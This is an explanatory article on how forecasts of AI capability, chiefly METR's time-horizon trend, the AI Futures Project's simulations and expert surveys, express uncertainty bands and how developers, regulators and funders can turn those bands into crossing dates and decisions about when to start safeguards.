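# How decision makers use probabilistic forecast bands for AI capabilities

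## Forecast paths, uncertainty bands and headline dates

A forecast of AI capability estimates how well future AI systems will perform on some measure, or when they will reach a stated level on it. AI developers, regulators and funders have reason to want such forecasts because safeguards, rules and research grants can take years to have an effect. Forecasters publish them as single years, curves with a shaded range, or probabilities spread over many years. The same belief can be expressed in any of these forms, and readers may make quite different plans depending on which one they see.

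In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, predicted how well AI would do software work by the end of the year. She used METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes half the time. The best system METR had measured by then had a time horizon of about five hours. Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of around 15 hours and an 80th percentile of around 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra 2026). Here is that forecast in three forms.

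| Form | Statement |
|---|---|
| Headline date | AI reaches a 24-hour time horizon at the end of 2026 |
| Band of levels at fixed dates | 60% chance of 8.5 to 13.5 hours at the end of June 2026, and of 15 to 40 hours at the end of December |
| Distribution over crossing dates | 20% chance of reaching 24 hours by early October 2026, 50% by the end of December, 80% by late May 2027 |

Only the December levels are Cotra's. The June levels and the crossing dates are calculated with the crude assumption that the horizon grows at a steady rate from five hours in mid-January.

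A forecast path is a forecast of one quantity at a series of future times, and an uncertainty band is the range around it that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. The crossing date is the day the measured capability first reaches a threshold, here 24 hours. A headline date is a single date that people quote as "the" forecast without its uncertainty. Someone who needs a safeguard in place before 24-hour systems exist and plans for the headline date of December has accepted an even chance of being late.

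Stating a range also lets readers see how much a forecaster's view has changed. Seven weeks later, METR put Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, at about 12 hours, and Cotra now guessed that the year would end above 100 hours. That is at least two and a half times her old 80th percentile, a much bigger revision than "sooner than the end of 2026" would convey.

### Mode, median, mean and band

A predictive distribution is the full set of probabilities that a forecaster gives to the possible outcomes. For example, a forecaster might give a milestone a 10% chance of arriving in 2027, 20% in 2028, 15% in 2029, 10% in 2030, 15% in 2032, and 10% each in 2035, 2040 and 2060. A quantile is the value that the outcome should fall below with a stated probability.

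| Term | Meaning | In this invented forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | the most probable single value | 2028 |
| Median | the 50% quantile | 2030 |
| Mean | the average, with each year weighted by its probability | about 2034 |
| 80% band | the range from the 10% to the 90% quantile | end of 2027 to end of 2040 |

The milestone has only a 30% chance of arriving by the end of the modal year. If the forecaster moves the last 10% of the probability from 2060 to 2100, the mean rises to about 2038, while the mode and median do not change. If the forecaster allows any chance that the milestone never arrives, the mean is no longer finite, but the median still is as long as that chance is below 50%.

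Newspapers have confused these statistics. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario (a description of a possible future, usually without a probability). The year 2027 was the authors' mode. For artificial general intelligence, co-author Daniel Kokotajlo's median was already 2028, and co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. When the group released a new model some months later, several newspapers reported a large delay. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that journalists had compared the old mode with the date the new model gives when every parameter is set to its median. That date can differ from the median of many simulated runs in which the parameters vary. The newspapers also attributed the date to Kokotajlo, although it was based on Lifland's parameters. Kokotajlo's median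 had moved from 2028 to December 2030 and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035, so both forecasts did move later, by roughly two and a half and three and a half years respectively.

By November 2026 the group had swung back. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) states in its title that the "intelligence explosion", a self-feeding acceleration of AI research by AI, will happen in 2027, but the forecast itself is more guarded. The group expects that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their separate methods put the superhuman researcher anywhere from February 2027 to mid-2028.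 That range shows how much the methods disagree and has no stated probability, so it is not an uncertainty band, though it is easy to mistake for one.

The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of the same milestone in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". Two forecasters on either side of 50% may hold almost the same distribution, yet seem to disagree strongly when readers see only their headline dates.

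A band around a forecast path can be pointwise, meaning it should contain the path at each individual time with the stated probability, or simultaneous, meaning it should contain the entire path with that probability. If an 80% pointwise band is checked in four quarters and misses are independent, the path will stay inside all four times with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If a path that misses once always misses every time, the probability is 80%. Actual capability paths probably lie between these cases, since a field that is ahead of forecast in March is usually still ahead in June. One safe way to build a simultaneous 80% band for four checks is to use a 95% pointwise range at each, because the chance of at least one miss is then at most 4 × 5%, or 20%.

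The appropriate band depends on the question. A pointwise band is enough for judging whether a threshold has been passed by December, because the best score to date never falls and so only December's level matters. A ministry that promises to reopen its plan the first time the measurements leave the band needs one that covers the whole path. With a pointwise band, it will reopen the plan more often than it expected.

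Once outcomes are known, forecasts can be judged by their coverage, which is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated band, and by their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. They can also be scored with a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe.

### What the forecasts measure

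Most of these forecasts rely on METR's time horizon. To find a model's horizon, METR times skilled people on each task, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds the time at which that chance is 50%. It also reports an 80% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, gives a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and a doubling time of roughly seven months since 2019.

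A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long the system works alone. The system can't necessarily do all of those tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic marking. METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer, who lacks the context of someone already in the job.

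When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, the results mostly fell within the earlier confidence intervals. But those intervals are very wide for the highest estimates. Cotra notes that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and since May 2026 METR has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable on that task suite. These intervals measure uncertainty about existing models, so a forecaster has to add uncertainty about the future.

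The growth rate is more reliable than the horizon levels. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a four-month doubling time, that would move the date a given horizon is reached by about five months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, which might bias the doubling time too.

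Multiplying the time horizon by a given factor is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

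Ramez Naam makes a more basic objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, where he argues that the horizon measures benchmark performance and overstates what AI does in real research. He cites OpenAI's internal data from June to October 2026, when the length of real tasks its AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. METR concedes that its tasks are cleaner than paid work. The objection does not undermine the horizon as a measure of performance on METR's own tasks, but an uncertainty band around the horizon does not cover how useful AI is in a laboratory or an office.

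METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe capabilities that matter for AI research as increasingly hard to measure.

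The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, into one score per model. Pooling benchmarks lets forecasters follow a trend after any single test has become too easy, but the resulting unit has no everyday meaning. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises a METR investigation, which found that scores on that version had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This interval, too, describes past growth.

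Forecasts of single benchmarks are easy to check because the score and the date are both clear. Scores can't exceed 100%, so a steep forecast path must eventually flatten even if the underlying ability keeps improving. Benchmark forecasts can still change broader beliefs about AI progress. In July 2022 Lifland wrote that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. His median for general AI was then about 2050, compared with about 2060 a year earlier.

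A developer's safety framework sets out which capabilities would call for which safeguards, and it usually describes those capability thresholds in words. The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has something similar in its systemic risk tiers, which are levels of risk or capability that a developer defines in advance and ties to safeguards. To draw a forecast path towards a verbal threshold, a forecaster must first choose a number to represent it, and that choice may be contestable. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge this difficulty in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* with their "automated coder" milestone, the point at which the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. They do not know which time horizon corresponds to this milestone, or whether any finite one does.

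Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed can involve judgement even after the event. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Cotra's view that Anthropic appears to have crossed it already, based on her reading of the policy and of METR's investigation.

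### Who has to decide

Developers decide when to start building a safeguard and how much computing capacity to order. When to start the safeguard depends on its lead time, or how long it takes to prepare. If the lead time is nine months, the developer needs to know how likely the dangerous capability is to arrive within nine months, and a median forecast of three years may not be reassuring. The decision about computing capacity is different because ordering too much and ordering too little both cost money.

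Regulators decide what rules to write, how many specialists to hire and when to review the rules. Because review dates are fixed in advance, regulators can often use a band of capability levels at the review date. Funders decide what to pay for and when. A foundation considering a five-year research programme wants to know the probability that the milestone arrives before the programme produces results. It can read that probability from a distribution over crossing dates, but not from a headline date.

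All three face the possibility of being wrong in either direction. Thezvi, who thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a realistic possibility, rejects plans that need more time than that, and also plans with no fallback if superintelligence doesn't arrive that year.

### Publishing, reading and acting

It is easy to confuse three claims about a forecast band: that someone published it, that a decision maker read it, and that it changed a decision. Publication is the simplest to establish. Cotra and the AI Futures Project, for example, have both published percentiles.

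Citations and press coverage are evidence that people read a forecast, but readers can miss its uncertainty band. Some newspapers that covered *AI 2027*, for example, implied that its authors were confident in the 2027 date. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls METR's chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large review of the science for policymakers. That is good evidence that the report's authors consulted the chart. But the chart mainly records past measurements, and a citation cannot show that any government chose differently because of a forecast's band.

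Showing that a band changed a decision requires more evidence. There must be a record from before the decision that names the range or one of its quantiles, and some reason to think that a different range would have led to a different choice. A small private example comes close. In February 2024 Kokotajlo wrote that he expected to need "the money" within three years, because his forecast reached a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence at about that point. He stated both the quantile and its relevance to his finances. But he used the median rather than the range, and the only evidence is his own account.

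Other cases fall short of acting on a forecast band. After METR's investigation of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts and called for a pause or a substantial slowing of frontier development. These were a changed belief and a recommendation from people who do not run an AI company. A developer that adds safeguards after tests show that a model has passed a threshold has made a real decision, but based it on a measurement. It would have acted on a forecast band if it had started the work earlier because the band showed an appreciable chance that a model would cross the threshold before the safeguards could be ready.

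## How uncertainty bands for AI capabilities are produced

Forecasters produce uncertainty bands in three main ways: they extend a past trend, simulate the forces that drive progress, or ask people for probabilities. Each way leaves something out, and a developer who plans to start a safeguard early because of a band needs to know what. The possible errors fall into four layers:

- Noise: an AI model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, and new models land above or below any trend.
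- Parameters: even if progress follows a straight line on the chart, a small sample leaves the line's slope and height uncertain.
- Choice of model: the line may have the wrong shape, or the forecaster may have fitted it to the wrong years.
- Measurement: the scores may be wrong, or may reflect something other than the ability that matters to the decision maker.

A band that accounts only for noise and uncertainty in the curve's parameters has the stated probability of containing the outcome only if the forecaster has picked the right type of curve and the measurements are sound.

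### Extending a trend

METR's trend begins with a large table of passes and fails. Its current suite has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks, and each AI model typically attempts each task eight times. A task's length, t, is the geometric mean of the times that successful people took. Where METR has no usable human times, it uses an expert's estimate. This applies to 29% of the tasks, according to the reanalysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian. For each AI model METR then finds the two numbers, h and β, that best fit the results in this formula:

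P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The formula gives a 50% chance of success when t equals h, so h is the time horizon. β controls how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the chance of success is 82% on one-hour tasks, 66% on four-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or about 70 minutes in this example.

METR next plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

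The interval comes from a bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. METR's program picks task families at random, allowing repeats, then tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks. It repeats the calculation on 10,000 such samples and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. The interval for the doubling time is much narrower than the intervals for individual horizons because a sample with many easy tasks raises every AI model's horizon at once, which moves the trend line up without changing its slope much.

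To turn the line into a crossing date, a forecaster counts the doublings that remain:

crossing date = release date of a known model + doubling time × log₂(threshold / that model's horizon)

METR's paper works through an example with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. A working month is about 167 hours, roughly eight doublings away. At 218 days each, these doublings take 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the trend would reach one month one doubling later, a delay of 0.6 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, the delay would be 4.8 years. An error in the growth rate therefore shifts a long forecast far more than an error in the starting level.

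METR's central estimate for the one-month horizon was mid-2029, with an 80% band about two years wide. The paper gives the end of the band as mid-2030 in one place and mid-2031 in another. METR tested how the date responds to different samples of tasks, attempts and AI models, to noise in the human times, and to some choices in the fitting. But it warns that the band leaves out future changes in the trend and the gap between METR's tasks and real work, which account for most of METR's uncertainty.

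#### The choice of years

The most important choice in this method is which years to include. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for three fitting windows. The crossing dates below assume growth continues at each rate from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025 and whose time horizon METR estimated at 320 minutes.

| Data in the fit | Doubling time | 95% interval | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
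|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 162–223 days (on the older task suite) | July 2028 |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 107–161 days | September 2027 |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | none given | February 2027 |

Changing the window moves the crossing date by almost 18 months. The interval around the 131-day figure covers only about nine months, from May 2027 to February 2028. Someone who sees only the band for a single window therefore misses the larger spread between windows.

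Each window can be reasonably defended. The full series has the most data and is the least sensitive to a temporary burst of progress. But o3 was further above the long-run trend than chance easily explains (p = 0.006), and a plausible cause is that developers have recently trained AI models to take many actions in sequence. METR thinks this training could keep speeding up growth or could be a one-time gain. When METR wrote the paper, it had only seven leading models from 2024 and 2025, so it put little confidence in the trend for those years alone. The choice of tasks also matters. When METR changed its task suite, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because its estimates for early versions of GPT-4 went down and its estimates for recent models went up.

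Forecasters who fit a line to the same years can still put different bands around it. METR's bootstrap for the doubling time redraws the tasks and keeps the AI models fixed, so its band reflects which tasks METR happened to write. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents affect the software business, keeps the tasks fixed and redraws the AI models 10,000 times, so its band reflects which models happened to come out. It reports the 5th to 95th percentiles of the dates on which the horizon reaches a working day, week, month and year. The study also follows METR's rule of leaving out models with horizons above 16 hours. This is sensible because METR can't measure them well, but dropping only the highest scores tends to flatten the fitted line.

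#### The shape of the curve

All these bands assume exponential growth. METR tried straight-line and hyperbolic growth in the horizon itself, and both fitted badly. It decided against more flexible curves because it had only 12 leading models and the exponential already explained at least 96% of the variation. That is a good reason to keep the curve simple, but it doesn't show that growth will stay exponential. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so past data can't show when, or whether, progress will level off. A curve that gradually steepens is just as hard to rule out. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a critical post, makes the same point.

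### Simulating the causes of progress

The AI Futures Project also starts from METR's trend, but lets the pace change as AI begins to help with AI research. The model that accompanied *AI 2027* in April 2025 estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. One of its two methods started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, projected its growth to a threshold each forecaster chose, and allowed for AI speeding up the research. Lifland set the threshold at ten years of work, and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic set it at a month and a half. The program repeatedly drew most inputs at random from ranges the forecasters had chosen and calculated a date each time, and the spread of these dates gave the uncertainty band.

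The forecasters put roughly 40% on a constant doubling time and roughly 40% on "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the blogger and computational physicist titotal showed that if the first superexponential doubling takes T months, n doublings take T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months, which is always less than 10T. The group's central value for T was 4.5 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months and passes any threshold by then, whatever its starting value.

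The table below shows the time needed to reach Lifland's ten-year threshold, counting a year as 2,000 working hours and ignoring any speed-up from AI research.

| Starting horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | about 6 years | about 3 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | about 20 years | under 4 years |

With the superexponential curve, making the first AI 60 billion times less capable delays the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder by about eight months. A Reddit user ran the group's program with the 15-nanosecond start and found that the most likely arrival date stayed in 2026, but the median moved to 2035.

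Titotal also objected that the program treated the 15 minutes and the 10% as exact. The 15 minutes hardly matters on the superexponential curve, but changing the 10% reduction to 5% would double the time until the horizon becomes infinite, from 45 months to 90. The band therefore left out uncertainty about one of the inputs that affected it most, and many random draws from the other inputs could not make up for this.

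Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledged some mistakes, paid titotal a $500 bounty and made changes. Lifland's updated version in June 2025 treated the 10% as uncertain. But they did not think the criticisms overturned their main conclusions, and they defended publishing an imperfect model because it let others see and attack their reasoning. They also argued for some kind of superexponential curve, because an AI that can do everything people can do, however long it takes them, has an infinite time horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. METR accepts this point in its paper. But the argument doesn't establish when the curve starts to bend or how sharply, which determine the forecast for the next few years, so titotal's objection to the particular 10% rule still stands.

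The group replaced the model in December 2025. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the new simulation goes through these steps:

1. It extends METR's trend to the horizon that the forecasters guess an automated coder would need.
2. It slows the trend if growth in computing power or research staff slows, and speeds it up as AI takes over research work. It can also make each doubling of the horizon easier or harder than the last.
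3. Once AI does all the coding, it estimates how quickly AI acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results, until AI matches the best human researcher.
4. It then estimates how quickly AI can improve itself without human researchers.

The program runs these steps many times with different parameter values. Some values are based on data, and the group describes the others as "intuitive guesses". Simulating a band therefore partly means converting the forecasters' opinions about growth rates and bottlenecks into opinions about dates. This is still useful because a reader who disagrees with one guess can change it and see how the date moves.

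The new model predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one. The group attributes this mainly to better modelling of how AI speeds up research, and says these improvements changed its views more than new evidence did. The same forecasters rebuilt their model within a year and their median moved by several years, which gives a rough idea of how much uncertainty the choice of model can add.

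Updating the inputs to an older simulation can change its forecast a lot, even when its structure stays the same. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which estimates the computing power needed for artificial general intelligence and accounts for AI speeding up research, originally gave 2040. With newer data on computing power and algorithms, it gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Lifland adjusts the simulation's output to produce his own forecast. With his parameters, the simulation's median for an automated coder was late 2030 and its 90th percentile was 2062. He moved the median to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile to 2085, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. His 10th percentile was mid-2027. He had similarly moved the earlier model's median from December 2028 to 2030. These adjustments are subjective, but he makes them to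 account for errors that the simulation can't include. Readers need to know which distribution they are looking at, especially if they care about the late end, where Lifland's judgement added 23 years.

### Asking people

Elicitation collects forecasts from people without requiring an explicit model. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP, a panel of experts who answer repeated surveys about AI, asks its members for quantiles and pools the answers. A member might say that a milestone has a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 90% chance by 2060. Survey organisers can draw a smooth curve through these points to approximate the member's predictive distribution.

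The method used to pool experts' forecasts can change the band a great deal. Suppose one expert's 80% band runs from 2027 to 2029 and another's from 2037 to 2039. Averaging the quantiles gives a band from 2032 to 2034, a period in which neither expert expects the milestone. Averaging the probabilities gives a band from about 2027 to 2038, which preserves the disagreement. Averaging the quantiles is reasonable if the experts have the same information and differ only through random error. If they disagree about how AI works, the wider band better describes what the panel knows.

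A panel's organisers may also publish the range of its members' medians. This range measures how much the members disagree, and it can be narrow even when every member is very uncertain. If 100 experts all give a median of 2035 and an 80% band from 2027 to 2080, the range of medians has zero width.

The form of the question also affects the answers. A survey can fix the year and ask for a probability ("How likely is this by 2040?"), or fix the probability and ask for a year ("By what year is there a 50% chance of this?"). Both questions are about the same probability curve, so a consistent forecaster would give matching answers. But in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, the two forms produced very different answers. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes the framing effects as "huge" and suggests that most experts have not thought much about the question.

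The wording of a survey question can shift the resulting band. Asked when an AI capability will have a 50% chance of existing, a researcher might name 2040. Asked instead for the chance that it will exist by 2040, the same researcher might say 30%, which would put the median some time after 2040. The survey's organisers could not tell from the answers alone which one to believe. Asking more researchers would not help, because a larger sample reduces random error but not the effect of the wording.

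The same survey's medians for artificial general intelligence, 2047 and 2116, differ because the questions defined the milestone differently. The earlier date was for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the later one was for machines that can fully automate every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, one would expect the dates to be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents were reacting to the wording.

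Individual forecasters often combine a trend with judgement. For her January 2026 forecast, Cotra started from the long-run trend, which implied a time horizon somewhat below 20 hours at the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours because the recent trend might be faster. Starting from five hours in mid-January, METR's 196-day doubling time gives about 17 hours by the end of December, the 131-day figure gives about 32, and the 89-day figure gives about 76. Her 60% band of 15 to 40 hours covered the results of the two slower rates and excluded that of the fastest. This exclusion was not necessarily a mistake, since a 60% band should miss the outcome two times in five. Most of the band's width came from her uncertainty about which trend to believe, which a bootstrap on any single window would not have captured.

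### Which layers each band includes

Any errors in the time horizons carry over into all the trend-based bands. METR's interval for a single AI model accounts for the limited sample of tasks, which often shifts a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes what the interval omits.

The bands omit uncertainty about the choice of success curve. For recent AI models, other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The standard curve can also give a model a shorter horizon when it succeeds on more tasks. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The standard curve assigns almost no probability to failure on very easy tasks, so a few such failures make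 the fitted curve slope more gently, which lengthens the 50% horizon.

The interval also doesn't account for error in the human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are probably shorter than they appear, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. METR's rough correction lowers the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

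METR found that reasonable alternatives mostly stay within its published intervals. This is less reassuring for a forecast than for a measurement, because the corrections fall mainly on the newest AI models and so would make the trend less steep, whereas a sample of unusually easy tasks raises the whole line. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian fitted more flexible curves, which predicted results on unseen tasks better than the standard type of curve on all 12 of their measures. These curves put some older AI models, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, outside METR's 95% intervals. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth has been exponential. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), written by a main author of the original paper, says that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

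| Band | Layers it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| METR's interval for one AI model's horizon | Noise between attempts, parameters, and the part of measurement that comes from sampling tasks | Choice of success curve, errors in human times |
| METR's interval for the doubling time | The same | Choice of AI models, years and growth curve, errors in human times |
| METR's band for the one-month horizon | Noise, parameters, some fitting choices, random errors in human times | Future changes in the trend, difference between the tasks and real work |
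| *The Customer Is the Builder*'s crossing dates | Noise between AI models, parameters | Sampling of tasks, growth curves other than exponential |
| AI Futures Project's December 2025 simulation | Parameters, and choice of model as far as the program allows growth to speed up or slow down | Data shortages, unknown mistakes in the model |
| Lifland's adjusted distribution | The simulation's layers, plus his judgement about its mistakes | Anything he did not think of |
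| Cotra's quantiles and expert panels | Potentially all four, by judgement | Whatever the forecasters overlooked, and the effect of the question's wording |

The bottom rows look the most complete, but outsiders can't check how much uncertainty a forecaster attributed to each layer. A bootstrap covers less, but anyone with the data can reproduce it.

Forecasters can include the missing layers of uncertainty when they can quantify them. In the earlier example of the date on which the horizon reaches 167 hours, starting from Opus 4.5 with the 131-day doubling time, uncertainty about the rate contributes a standard deviation of about 70 days, and uncertainty about Opus 4.5's horizon contributes about the same. If a forecaster also gives each of METR's three fitting windows a one-third chance of being right, the differences between the windows add a standard deviation of about 220 days. The variances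 (the squares of the standard deviations) of independent errors add, so the total standard deviation is about 240 days, and the choice of window accounts for over four-fifths of the variance. If METR ran enough extra tasks to halve both of the smaller errors, the total would fall only to about 225 days.

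## Turning a band into a date and a decision

A band of capability levels can be converted into a distribution over crossing dates if it describes the frontier, meaning the best result that any AI system has achieved so far. The frontier never falls. If Xₜ is its level at time t, c is the threshold and T is the crossing date, then:

P(T ≤ t) = P(Xₜ ≥ c)

The probability that the frontier reaches the threshold by June is the same as the probability that it is at or above the threshold in June, because the frontier does not fall back below a threshold once it has reached it. For example, if it first reaches the threshold in March, it will still be at or above it in June.

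If a quantity can fall, the chance that it crosses a threshold by June is higher than the chance that it is above the threshold in June. For example, the score of one company's newest model might cross in March and drop back by June. The chance of a crossing is exactly twice as high if the quantity starts below the threshold and moves continuously at random with no trend. Even a frontier's recorded value can fall when an evaluator corrects an error, as METR did in March 2026, so a plan tied to a crossing date needs to state whether a later correction can undo the crossing.

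Readers can convert a band into dates on a chart by drawing a horizontal line at the threshold and seeing where it meets the edges of the band. The upper edge of an 80% band is the 90% quantile of the level, and it meets the line at the early date, which is the 10% quantile of the crossing date.

### A worked example

The following illustrative forecast starts from a 12-hour time horizon on 5 February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and estimates when the time horizon of frontier models will reach 167 hours, or one working month. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* uses this threshold partly because new employees start to produce value after about a month, so an AI with a one-month horizon might also be able to learn the context of a job.

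Going from 12 to 167 hours takes log₂(167/12), or about 3.8, doublings. The forecaster assumes that the doubling time D is constant but is unsure of its value, so gives it a lognormal distribution (the logarithm of D follows a bell curve) with a median of 130 days and an 80% range of 89 to 190 days. These values are close to the doubling times that METR found with different fitting windows. After t days the level is 12 × 2^(t/D) hours, and it reaches 167 hours after about 3.8 × D days.

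| Date | 10% quantile of level | Median level | 90% quantile of level | Chance that the frontier has reached 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2026 | 23 hours | 31 hours | 49 hours | under 0.1% |
| 5 February 2027 | 45 hours | 84 hours | 206 hours | 15% |
| 5 August 2027 | 88 hours | 221 hours | 843 hours | 63% |
| 5 February 2028 | 172 hours | 588 hours | about 3,500 hours | 91% |

The 15% in the second row is the chance that D is 96 days or less, since 3.8 doublings must fit into 365 days. The same calculation for every date gives the full distribution of the crossing date:

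| Statistic | Crossing date |
|---|---|
| Mode | early May 2027 |
| Median | mid-June 2027 |
| Mean | early July 2027 |
| 80% range | January 2027 to January 2028 |

Any of the first three could serve as the headline date. They are only two months apart, while the 80% range is more than a year wide.

The example can already be roughly checked. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a work week. OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September 2026, when the example's median is 37 hours and its 80% range is 26 to 62 hours. A 40-hour week is close to that median, but the reported figure is second-hand, rounded and for a single model.

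#### If the crossing may never happen

Now suppose the forecaster gives a 10% chance that the frontier never reaches 167 hours, and reduces all the other probabilities by a tenth. The median moves from mid-June to early July 2027, and there is no longer a mean. The 80% range no longer has a late end, because the latest tenth of the distribution is now "never". But its early end moves by less than a week, and the chance of a crossing within a year falls only from 15% to 14%. Doubts about whether AI will ever reach a threshold can therefore matter little to someone deciding whether to prepare this year.

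#### If the starting level is wrong

The example treats the 12 hours as exact, although METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the results gave little evidence of where its abilities end. The median crossing date would be mid-November 2027 if the true starting level were 5.3 hours, and late July 2026 if it were 66 hours.

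Allowing for errors of this size, centred on 12 hours, leaves the median crossing date almost unchanged but raises the chance of a crossing within a year from 15% to about 24%. Extra uncertainty often puts more probability on both early and late dates, so the median can stay the same while the case for acting early becomes stronger.

### Whether to start now

Suppose a safeguard takes a year to prepare and costs $10 million. If AI reaches the threshold by the end of that year and the safeguard isn't in place, there will be a $100 million loss that the safeguard would have prevented.

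| | Frontier reaches 167 hours by 5 February 2027 | Frontier does not |
|---|---|---|
| Start now | $10 million | $10 million |
| Don't start | $100 million | nothing |

If p is the probability of a crossing within the year, not starting has an expected cost of p × $100 million. Starting is cheaper when p is greater than 10%. The cost-loss rule is to prepare when the probability of a crossing within the lead time exceeds the cost of preparing divided by the avoidable loss. People use the same rule with weather forecasts to decide whether to pay for a tent at an outdoor party. Only the avoidable loss counts, so if the harm would be $200 million and the safeguard would prevent half of it, the loss to use is still $100 million.

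The probability in the example is 15%, so the company should start now. A planner who instead counts back one year from the median crossing date will wait until June 2026 and have an even chance of being late. Starting now still leaves a 15% chance of being late. The company would have had to start on 9 January, four weeks before the example begins, to reduce that to 10%.

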